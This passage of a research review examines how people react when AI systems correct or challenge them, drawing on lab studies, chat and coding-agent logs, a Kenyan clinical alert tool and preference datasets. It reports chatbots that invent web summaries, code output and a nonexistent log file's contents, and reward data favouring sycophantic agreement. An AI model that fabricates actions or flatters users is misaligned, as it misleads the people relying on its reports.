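An explanation can make people more likely to accept advice without making them feel less pressured. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 328 people watched short videos of someone using eight applications, including a film recommender, a car navigation system and a home climate control. Half saw versions that explained why the system made its recommendation. Participants then rated how much such a system might frustrate, irritate or anger its user.

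Across all eight applications, explanations had no significant effect on reactance (p = 0.72). They lowered reactance by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale for car navigation but raised it by about 0.26 points for climate control. The increase for climate control is surprising because Heatherly and colleagues had found that giving a reason reduced reactance to a smart thermostat that proposed an unwelcome temperature.

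Sankaran and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when people have to act on a recommendation immediately. That fits the navigation system, where a driver can use the reason to choose a route. The climate control adjusted the temperature automatically, so its explanation may have seemed like a justification for a decision already made for the driver. If so, reasons should reduce annoyance mainly when the user still has a choice. But participants were guessing how another person would feel about a recommendation, and nobody told them they had made a mistake.

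### How people read confident wording

Stated confidence gives users a simple way to decide how much weight to put on a correction, but it helps only if it is informative. An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the statements it calls 80% likely are true.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested calibration in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They asked GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to answer exam questions and express their certainty in words. When GPT-4o expressed complete or nearly complete certainty, about 15% of its answers were wrong, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. For the smaller Llama model, 49% of such answers were wrong across the five languages. All three models date from 2024, so these error rates may not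 apply to newer ones.

The researchers then showed bilingual people difficult geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the model's answer, so they had to judge by the wording and what they already knew. In every language, they relied on confidently worded replies often enough to risk accepting many wrong answers.

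Bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer, one that expresses doubt, in Japanese than on its equivalent in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often in ordinary conversation, so "I think" may convey less doubt to them. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but people still over-relied on its answers because they took the hedges less seriously. A developer who tests a hedge in English therefore can't assume its translation will have the same effect.

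Leaving out any statement of confidence doesn't solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied even more on plain answers than on strongly worded ones. Users may therefore hear "the total is 412" as at least as certain as "the total is definitely 412".

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether hedges help people catch an AI's errors. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI that can see the available pieces chooses one, places it and reports what it has done. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who took the describer's role and said whether they would accept each move. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time.

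One group read the AI's original messages, which were often vague. Other groups read the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece, either alone or with hedges. In one hedged version, the researchers used the right answers to hedge only wrong moves, about half of them. In the other, they hedged wherever the model's uncertainty was high.

| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
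|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With a description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With a description, and hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

People who read the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably and had almost no downside, because people could compare the piece with the one they had asked for. This is further evidence that detail is most useful when people can check it.

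Hedges placed only on wrong moves helped even more. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. With these hedges, people judged the moves about as well as another group that could see the puzzle board.

But a real assistant can't identify in advance which of its statements are wrong. The more realistic version placed hedges according to the model's uncertainty, and 69% of them were on wrong moves. Since about 64% of all the moves were wrong, this was hardly better than placing them at random. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge was 62%, compared with 56% with the description alone. The number of moves was small, and this version did not differ significantly from the description alone,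 but it was significantly worse than well-placed hedges at helping people distinguish right moves from wrong ones.

The model's uncertainty was useless because, on the moves used in the human experiment, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. The model was not generally overconfident. Across all the recorded moves, it gave its chosen piece an average probability of 55% and was right 53% of the time. But good hedging also requires confidence to be lower when the model is wrong. A model with 55% confidence in every move would match its accuracy equally well and give people no idea which moves to check.

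Errors can be especially hard for a model to flag when the wrong answer resembles the right one. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model tended to settle on a single lookalike with almost as much confidence as before. Similarly, an AI correcting a user could give a plausible but wrong answer without hedging.

In this experiment, the AI was reporting its own moves, not objecting to anyone's mistake. A simple calculation shows why it should also matter where an AI hedges its corrections. Suppose an assistant makes 100 objections, each with an alternative answer, and 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The user accepts 80% of plain objections and 40% of hedged ones, and has no other way to judge them. As before, accepting a right objection gains one correct answer and accepting a wrong one loses one.

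| Invented example | Right objections accepted | Wrong objections accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| 30 hedges, all on wrong objections | 56 | 12 | 44 |
| 30 hedges, placed at random | 47.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Hedges on all 100 objections | 28 | 12 | 16 |

Randomly placed hedges are worse than none, and an assistant that hedges everything loses half its value. If an objection has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it changes the expected number of correct answers by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 0.5. If a hedge's only effect is to make people less likely to accept an objection, it should help only when the objection is more likely wrong than right. Hedging also makes sense at higher probabilities if a wrong correction would do more harm than the original mistake.

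A hedge can do better if it leads the user to check the answer. An assistant that is 70% sure of a date could say so and suggest where to look it up, which may help the user catch some wrong corrections and still accept the right ones. But checking doesn't always help. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which people followed an AI more when it displayed high confidence, but made no better decisions overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedging helps only to the extent that the stated confidence matches the AI's accuracy, and it helps most when the user has another way to find the answer.

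### One mistake and three objections

Suppose a shopkeeper raises the price of a £100 lamp by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. The shopkeeper asks an assistant to write an announcement saying that the lamp is back to its original price, but it now costs £96. The three objections below are invented, and the predictions extend results from other tasks.

| Objection | What the evidence predicts |
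|---|---|
| "You should not send that. You should say that the lamp costs £96." | The shopkeeper will probably notice the correction, but the commanding tone may cause annoyance, as it did for Cox and colleagues' participants. Without a reason, the shopkeeper has to trust the assistant or redo the sum. |
| A long, cheerful announcement with the wrong price, followed by "You may want to double-check how the two changes combine." | This should cause little annoyance, but the shopkeeper may miss the objection or take it as optional, as many readers in *Pushback in a Haystack* seem to have done. The hedge is also misplaced, because the assistant has no reason to doubt the arithmetic. |
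| "The lamp now costs £96, not £100. The rise took it to £120, and 20% of £120 is £24. Shall I put £96 in the announcement?" | This version says plainly that the price is wrong and leaves the decision to the shopkeeper, so it should correct the mistake more often than the second version and annoy less than the first. The shopkeeper can also check the sum, and so has a good chance of catching the assistant if it is the one that has slipped. |

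## Reactions to correction in deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers gave people a task and decided when the assistant would disagree. In ordinary use, people bring their own problems, can leave whenever they like and have to live with the results, so records of these conversations can suggest whether the findings apply outside the laboratory. But the disagreements in these records are not randomly assigned. An assistant usually challenges people because of something they said, and people who make doubtful claims may also differ from others in how they take criticism.

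### Challenges in everyday chats

WildChat is a public collection of conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines WildChat replies in which the chatbot took a clear stance on a position the user had stated as their own. The main comparison covers 855 conversations in which the chatbot challenged the user's position and 922 in which it endorsed the position. A language model read the user's next message on its own and classified whether the user was objecting, which included doubting or disputing the reply, or insisting on the original position.

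Among users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Most people who received a clear challenge therefore didn't argue with it in their next message.

Users who didn't object to a challenge from the chatbot did not necessarily accept it. Only 2.1% of replies acknowledged the chatbot's point, and another 5.7% complained that it had misread the request. More than 70% did neither and raised no objection. The share of users persuaded would be about 2% if only those who acknowledged the point were persuaded, and close to 80% if everyone who didn't object was. We cannot tell from the log which figure is nearer the truth.

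Users who never replied are even harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after a correction may have got what they needed, or may have lost patience and asked another chatbot. In WildChat, users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement. In Huang's random sample of 300 conversations, counting users who left as not objecting lowered the rates of objection to 14.0% and 6.7%.

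The 20.5% figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Huang looked for explicit challenges, which may provoke more argument than typical ones. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users objected, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 2% and 22%. The 20.5% figure could also be too low, because the labelling model caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public test set and may have missed many objections in WildChat. The challenged and endorsed conversations also differed in topic, date and length, which could account for part of the gap between them.

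### Right and wrong challenges

Huang also compared cases in which the chatbot's position was right with cases in which it was wrong, and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to judge which were which. When the chatbot challenged the user, Sol judged whether the chatbot's disagreement was right. When the chatbot endorsed the user's position, Sol judged whether that position was right. The last column of the table shows the results when another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, read the same conversations and wrote the user's next message.

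| Share of replies that objected | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more often when the chatbot challenged them than when it agreed with them, whether or not it was right. Its correctness seems to have mattered less to them. For each kind of reply, objection rates differed by about five percentage points between correct and incorrect replies.

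Huang had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and no human checked which positions were correct. Challenges labeled incorrect were often unwarranted objections or refusals rather than factual errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also judged a sample of the challenges, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of GPT-6.1 Sol (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Under Claude's labels, real users objected to 13.8% of correct challenges and 26.6% of incorrect ones, so they may have been better at spotting bad challenges than the table suggests. Under either model's labels, though, roughly three-quarters of the replies to incorrect challenges contained no objection.

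The simulated user tended to check the chatbot's accuracy more than defend a position. It objected to 27.1% of both challenges and endorsements, mainly because the chatbot seemed wrong. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer would have to wait forever to see it happen. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross the event horizon. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user pointed out the flaw in it, despite being assigned the role of the person who believed it.

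This is a problem when simulated users are used to test whether an assistant gives way under pressure, because a simulator like this one applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, whereas real people also insist when the assistant is right. Simulators built on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected more to challenges than to endorsements, as real users do, but they objected far too often. The Sonnet version disputed half of all challenges, while real users in the same conversations disputed 21.4%.

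### Users who expect too much of the chatbot

Some WildChat users wrongly assumed that the chatbot could open web pages, run programs or draw pictures. Its public configuration shows that it could not. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations involving the Python programming language and found 450 with at least one request based on such an assumption.

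The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. Only 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit statement such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". In others, the chatbot added a vague caveat, offered a program for the user to run, or pretended to have done what the user asked, for example by summarising web pages it had never seen or reporting the output of code it had never run.

When the chatbot did admit a limit, some users adapted at once. Several who had asked it to read a web page pasted in the text. One who had asked for a chart accepted that the chatbot could only supply code to draw it. Others persisted. A user who got code instead of a picture wrote, "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window". Over five turns, another requested graphs of stock prices, although the chatbot had explained that it could not make images. O'Brien and colleagues give these as examples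 without counting them, so we don't know which reaction was more common.

Chatbots sometimes gave in when users insisted. One user repeatedly asked to see the contents of a log file that didn't exist. The chatbot first explained that the file's name was only a placeholder from its own example, then invented the contents. Users who have seen a chatbot back down like this have some reason to doubt its next refusal, even when that refusal is correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that insisting may be rational when people know the system can make things up.

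A clear correction may also last longer than a vague one. The chatbot explicitly admitted a limit in 63% of the conversations in which people wanted an image or other non-text output, but in only 25% of those in which they expected it to use the internet. Of the 144 users who expected internet access, 18% made the same assumption again in a later conversation. None of the 62 who wanted non-text output did so. (The researchers identified users by their internet addresses, which several people may share.)

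People may have learned from the plain refusals. Alternatively, those who were refused a picture may have stopped using the chatbot, while those who received a convincing invented summary had more reason to come back. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

### Coding agents that stop to ask

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response.

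Such a question is mild pushback at most, since it may only be about which of two approaches the developer prefers. Baumann and colleagues count the agent's questions but not developers' responses to them, so the figures don't show whether people welcomed the questions or found them irritating.

The timing of developers' interruptions offers some indirect evidence. The step where an agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out makes up only 0.1% of the agents' recorded actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions by developers. Developers evidently use that moment to change course before the agent touches any code. An agent that has doubts about a request might therefore do best to raise them in the plan.

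Developers also objected to the agent's work far more often than it questioned theirs. They interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and in about 46% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. This is much higher than the 20.5% in Huang's study, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the developers were mostly responding to finished work and Baumann and colleagues also counted changes to the requirements partway through a task. A model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was an objection matched those of human reviewers about 79% of the time.

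Part of the difference may still be real, because programmers can often run the code and see whether it works. Objections were especially common, at 74%, in a group of requests about user interfaces, perhaps because mistakes such as a misplaced button are easy to see.

Baumann and colleagues could not observe every failure. The logging tool saves a session only when the developer commits code (records a change in the project's history), so the data leave out sessions where a developer got fed up with the agent and threw everything away. The developers were also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

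### Error alerts in Kenyan clinics

A study at Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, gives much better evidence about whether people act on corrections. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' notes during a visit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

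Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews what they wrote. A green tick means there are no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up marks a serious concern and gives a reason and a suggested action. The clinician has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

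Penda had already tried a version that gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button. They used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases where a clinician had not followed correct and practical advice.

To test the new version, Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive its alerts. From the end of January to mid-April 2025, 57 clinicians worked with the alerts and 49 without them, in almost 40,000 visits. The tool also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. This comparison, which chat logs don't allow, shows how often problems disappear without correction.

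Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response about some part of the visit was still red. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so clinicians who saw the alerts were leaving almost as many problems unresolved as those who did not. They didn't seem to dislike the tool, since about 87% of their ratings of its responses in the first two weeks were thumbs-up.

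By the end of the study, the share left in red had fallen to about 20% among clinicians with alerts and was still about 40% among the others. Penda had made several changes in the meantime:

- Engineers cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds. Delays had often made the advice arrive too late.
- Penda adjusted the thresholds for alerts, so that the tool stopped asking for tests the clinics did not offer or details that clinicians there do not normally record.
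- Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, using real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care.
- Managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers. Many were surprised by their own position.

These changes overlapped, so the study cannot show which mattered most. They also did not work for everyone. The rate fell to zero among the tenth of clinicians who were best at resolving alerts, but rose again towards the end among the worst. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group had lost all interest in the tool.

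The published rates allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians acted on alerts. Late in the study, about 35% of visits with the tool began with a red response and 20% ended with one, so at least 15 of every 35 visits that began in red (43%) didn't end in red. Some would have changed anyway as the clinician completed the notes. Among clinicians who saw no alerts, 45% to 50% of visits began in red and about 40% ended in red.

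### Whether the alerts reduced errors

To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors by clinicians who received alerts.

| Reduction in errors | First month | Main period | Main period, visits with a red alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
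| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% | 17.9% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 18.0% |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were not statistically significant in the first month, before the coaching and rankings began. In the main period they were significant, at about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. The language model was the same throughout, so the improvement probably came from changes in how the tool worked and how clinicians used it. The figure for tests in visits with a red alert is too uncertain to interpret.

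The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also judged only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Better record-keeping could explain some of the apparent improvement, especially in the patient's history.

Ignoring an alert was not always a mistake. Across both groups, the physicians saw no serious problem with the diagnosis in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis. The alerts were still informative, because the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of these visits, compared with 20.5% of those left in green. For tests, the colour of the last response was not clearly related to errors. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

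Korom and colleagues do not report separately how often clinicians followed right and wrong alerts, so we can't calculate appropriate reliance as defined earlier. This matters because the rankings rewarded clinicians for clearing alerts, whether or not the alerts were right, which could lead someone to follow a bad one. Penda reviewed the 12 safety reports that staff filed during the study and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases handled by clinicians with the tool, it found that seeing or heeding an alert would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One was the death of an infant early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear.

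Clinicians may also have learned from being corrected. The share of visits that began in red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with alerts but stayed about the same among those without them. Clinicians with alerts seem to have started avoiding common problems before the tool could point them out, although they may partly have learned what to write to avoid alerts. The extra care took time, since the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

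### A later trial of patients' health

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily make patients healthier, so Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult again in a randomised trial, published as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. From April to July 2025, 52 clinical officers used the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. Together they treated 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics.

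Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool again judged that those with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. But treatment failed within 14 days at similar rates, 2.2% for patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant, ReachMD reports. With only about 200 failures in the whole trial, a modest benefit or harm would have been hard to detect.

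Individual corrections can still matter a lot. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed a child's condition and sent him home. After the tool's check, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Such stories come from clinicians who followed good advice and later learned it was right. Clinicians who wrongly dismissed an alert may never hear what happened to the patient.

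### Why field and laboratory rates differ

In the earlier experiment with psychology students, 80% adopted a chatbot's correct answer in their first conversation with it. At first, Penda's clinicians left about as many visits in red as colleagues who saw no alerts. Much of this difference may come from how much attention people gave the correction, rather than from pride or distrust. The students had to read the chatbot's arguments and had nothing else to do, while the clinicians were seeing a patient, received alerts late and could dismiss the pop-up with a click.

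Higher stakes can make people more or less willing to act on a correction. A student loses nothing by changing a quiz answer, but a clinician who accepts an alert may have to examine the patient again or order another test, and remains responsible if the advice is wrong. That responsibility also gives the clinician a good reason to check the alert. Confident people may ignore a correction even when the stakes are low, as the self-rated experts in the financial experiment did.

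People also differ in how easily they can find out who was right. A programmer can run the code, and a user who asked for a picture can see that none has appeared. But someone discussing black holes with a chatbot may never learn the answer, and a clinician may not see the patient again. Without the feedback some of the students received, people have little to learn from. This may be one reason WildChat users objected at fairly similar rates whether the AI's challenge was right or wrong.

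Users may also be corrected in front of other people. Penda first considered checking a visit only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Politeness theory would predict this, since a clinician loses more face by accepting a correction in front of a patient than in private. Korom and colleagues moved the check earlier so that clinicians could change their minds before telling the patient what to do next.

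Patients may also be less satisfied when a clinician follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic. In an unplanned analysis by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

Colleagues had the opposite influence, because the rankings made it embarrassing to ignore the tool. An audience can therefore encourage or discourage adoption, depending on what it expects. The chat users and clinicians in these studies received their corrections privately, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how people respond to bots such as Grok, which can contradict them publicly on the social network X. There, a person's followers can see whether they back down or keep repeating a false claim.

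## What surveys, ratings and preference data show about disagreement

Conversation logs show what people do after an assistant corrects them, but rarely what they think of the correction. Researchers can learn people's *stated preferences* by asking what they want from an assistant, and their *revealed preferences* by looking at which responses they choose or rate highly. The two may conflict, as when someone says they want honesty but then picks a flattering answer.

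### What people ask for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for PRISM, an existing dataset. The survey asked people to imagine telling an AI how to behave, and to describe in a few sentences the traits they wanted and the behaviour they didn't want.

Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers. Friendliness and care came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Prudence, for example admitting uncertainty or considering several viewpoints, appeared in 18% of answers, and obedience in only 5%.

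These answers suggest that many people would accept a correction, but the survey didn't ask about being corrected. Someone who writes "be accurate" may be thinking of the AI's mistakes rather than their own. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suspect that some of the insistence on facts reflects frustration with AI systems that make things up. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it.

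People meant different things by truth. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted expert consensus or cited sources, and a few wanted facts even if they were unpopular. An assistant that cites experts when telling a user they are wrong about a disputed policy might satisfy people who wanted expert consensus but annoy those who wanted to decide for themselves.

About 18% of respondents opposed an AI that promotes its own position or tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others worried about political or commercial bias. These people might welcome a correction to their arithmetic but resent being told not to quit their job, as reactance theory would predict.

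The percentages are approximate, because two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.49). The respondents were English-speaking crowd-workers, who may not be typical of their countries.

### Where the case against human ratings began

The claim that people reward agreement owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. To produce these comparisons, crowd-workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose one to continue with (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

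Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of these comparisons from the part of the dataset about helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices, using this formula:

probability of choosing reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

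Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that people seem to give the feature. Suppose matching the user's beliefs has a weight of 0.24 and truthfulness has a weight of 0.20. If the replies differ only in how well they match the user's beliefs, people choose the better match 56% of the time. If the better match is also less truthful, *x* is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, and people choose it 51% of the time.

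Those weights are invented, but their size is realistic, because no feature in the study changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a reply. All else being equal, the data therefore slightly favoured agreement, but other features could outweigh it.

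The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a much larger reward model trained on the same data. However, the analysis did not separate agreement with correct beliefs from agreement with mistaken ones. If most of the crowd-workers' beliefs were right, some of the preference for agreement would have been sensible.

### Well-written falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to select the best.

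The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a reply that agreed with the user's misconception above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure may reflect a preference for explanations more than for agreement, because only the agreeable reply in that comparison argued its case.

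These percentages are a model's scores, not people's choices. When crowd-workers compared the agreeable reply with the explained correction, they mostly chose the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could recognise a persuasive falsehood. Users who hold the belief might find the falsehood more appealing or learn more from the correction.

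### Measuring agreement when the user may be right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed the missing question of whether agreement was appropriate. The researchers, at Meta, examined three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, described above.
- Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one.
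- Community Alignment, in which paid annotators in five countries chose among four responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, created it to capture a wider range of values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview as a grader. It first identified the user's claims and classified each as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then scored each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit agreement, with softer challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies and omissions in between.

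From these scores, the researchers calculated an *agreeability margin*, which is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive margin means that people tended to choose the more agreeable response, and zero means that they favored neither overall.

| Preferred response was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
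|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (percentage points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, so people were often choosing for some reason other than agreement. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% or 53% in Community Alignment. In a separate study, *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues also found more flattery and validation in preferred responses across four datasets, but the differences were again small.

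The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of 299 test items. Two other grading models also produced positive margins in all three datasets. But the graders often differed on which response in a pair was more agreeable, so the overall direction is more certain than the exact margins.

The margin also cannot show that people chose a response because it agreed with them. The two responses in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been clearer, longer or better informed.

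### Where agreement was warranted

Much of the preference for agreement occurred in cases where the user was right. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for several kinds of claims.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
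| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The positive margins for valid claims are no evidence that people want flattery, since the agreement was warranted.

The last row is more worrying. In one of the researchers' examples of a moral or interpersonal conversation, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's online ratings using several accounts. A sycophantic response encourages the plan, while a better one sympathises but points out that the reviews would be fake, and suggests posting one honest, detailed review instead.

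When users made invalid claims of this general kind, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, a larger margin than for valid claims of fact. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 23.4-point figure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on only about 100 could be off by around 14 points in either direction. They also classified each conversation by its least valid claim, although Chatbot Arena conversations contained 2.5 claims on average. In a conversation classed as invalid, the agreeable response could have been agreeing partly with other, sound claims.

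The preference for agreeable responses also varied with the user's attitude. The grader rated users as having low openness if they seemed defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled. When users made valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable response was 21.8 points for users with low openness and 13.4 for those who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5, so they slightly favoured the less agreeable response. The corresponding margins were positive in HH-RLHF (+6.7) and Community Alignment (+4.1), so users who invited criticism did not always favour the less agreeable response.

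Higher stakes had no consistent effect on people's willingness to choose a response that challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

### Who rates, and under what instructions

Raters' instructions might explain why the datasets differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena visitors vote for the answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment annotators may think more carefully about the values each response expresses. The researchers did not test this explanation.

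HH-RLHF offers mixed support for the idea that asking raters to value honesty weakens their preference for agreement. Bai and colleagues asked crowd-workers to choose the more helpful and honest response and told them that "lying isn't helpful". These raters favored agreement by only a small margin when the user made an invalid moral claim, as we might expect if the instruction worked, but their margin overall was the largest. Asking for honesty may help raters resist a bad claim without changing their general preference for agreement.

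Instructions can also cover what to do when goals conflict. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, told raters that being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful. Raters could still choose a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, if the stakes were not high. A rater following these rules should choose a correct objection over a pleasant falsehood, if they know which is true. None of the three datasets in the Meta study used these instructions, so the study can't show whether the instructions reduce the margin.

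Community Alignment also differed in ways unrelated to instructions. Zhang and colleagues had a model write three responses representing diverse values for the opening turn of each conversation, and they added a fourth, default response. The four responses may have differed more in values than in how much they agreed with the user, which would help explain why almost 70% of comparisons were ties. Some opening messages were written in advance, so annotators were not always judging replies to their own claims.

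The annotators had training, attention checks and hourly pay, and often had to explain their choices. Any of these could have made them more careful than casual voters. Three of the Meta study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, so an independent comparison of the datasets would be useful.

The overall margin in Community Alignment is small, but some of the margins within it are larger. Among annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves. These annotators seem to have favoured responses that agreed with mistaken facts but rejected those that validated users' self-images too much. Both figures come from fewer than 400 comparisons, and each time an annotator chose among four responses, the choice counted as three comparisons.

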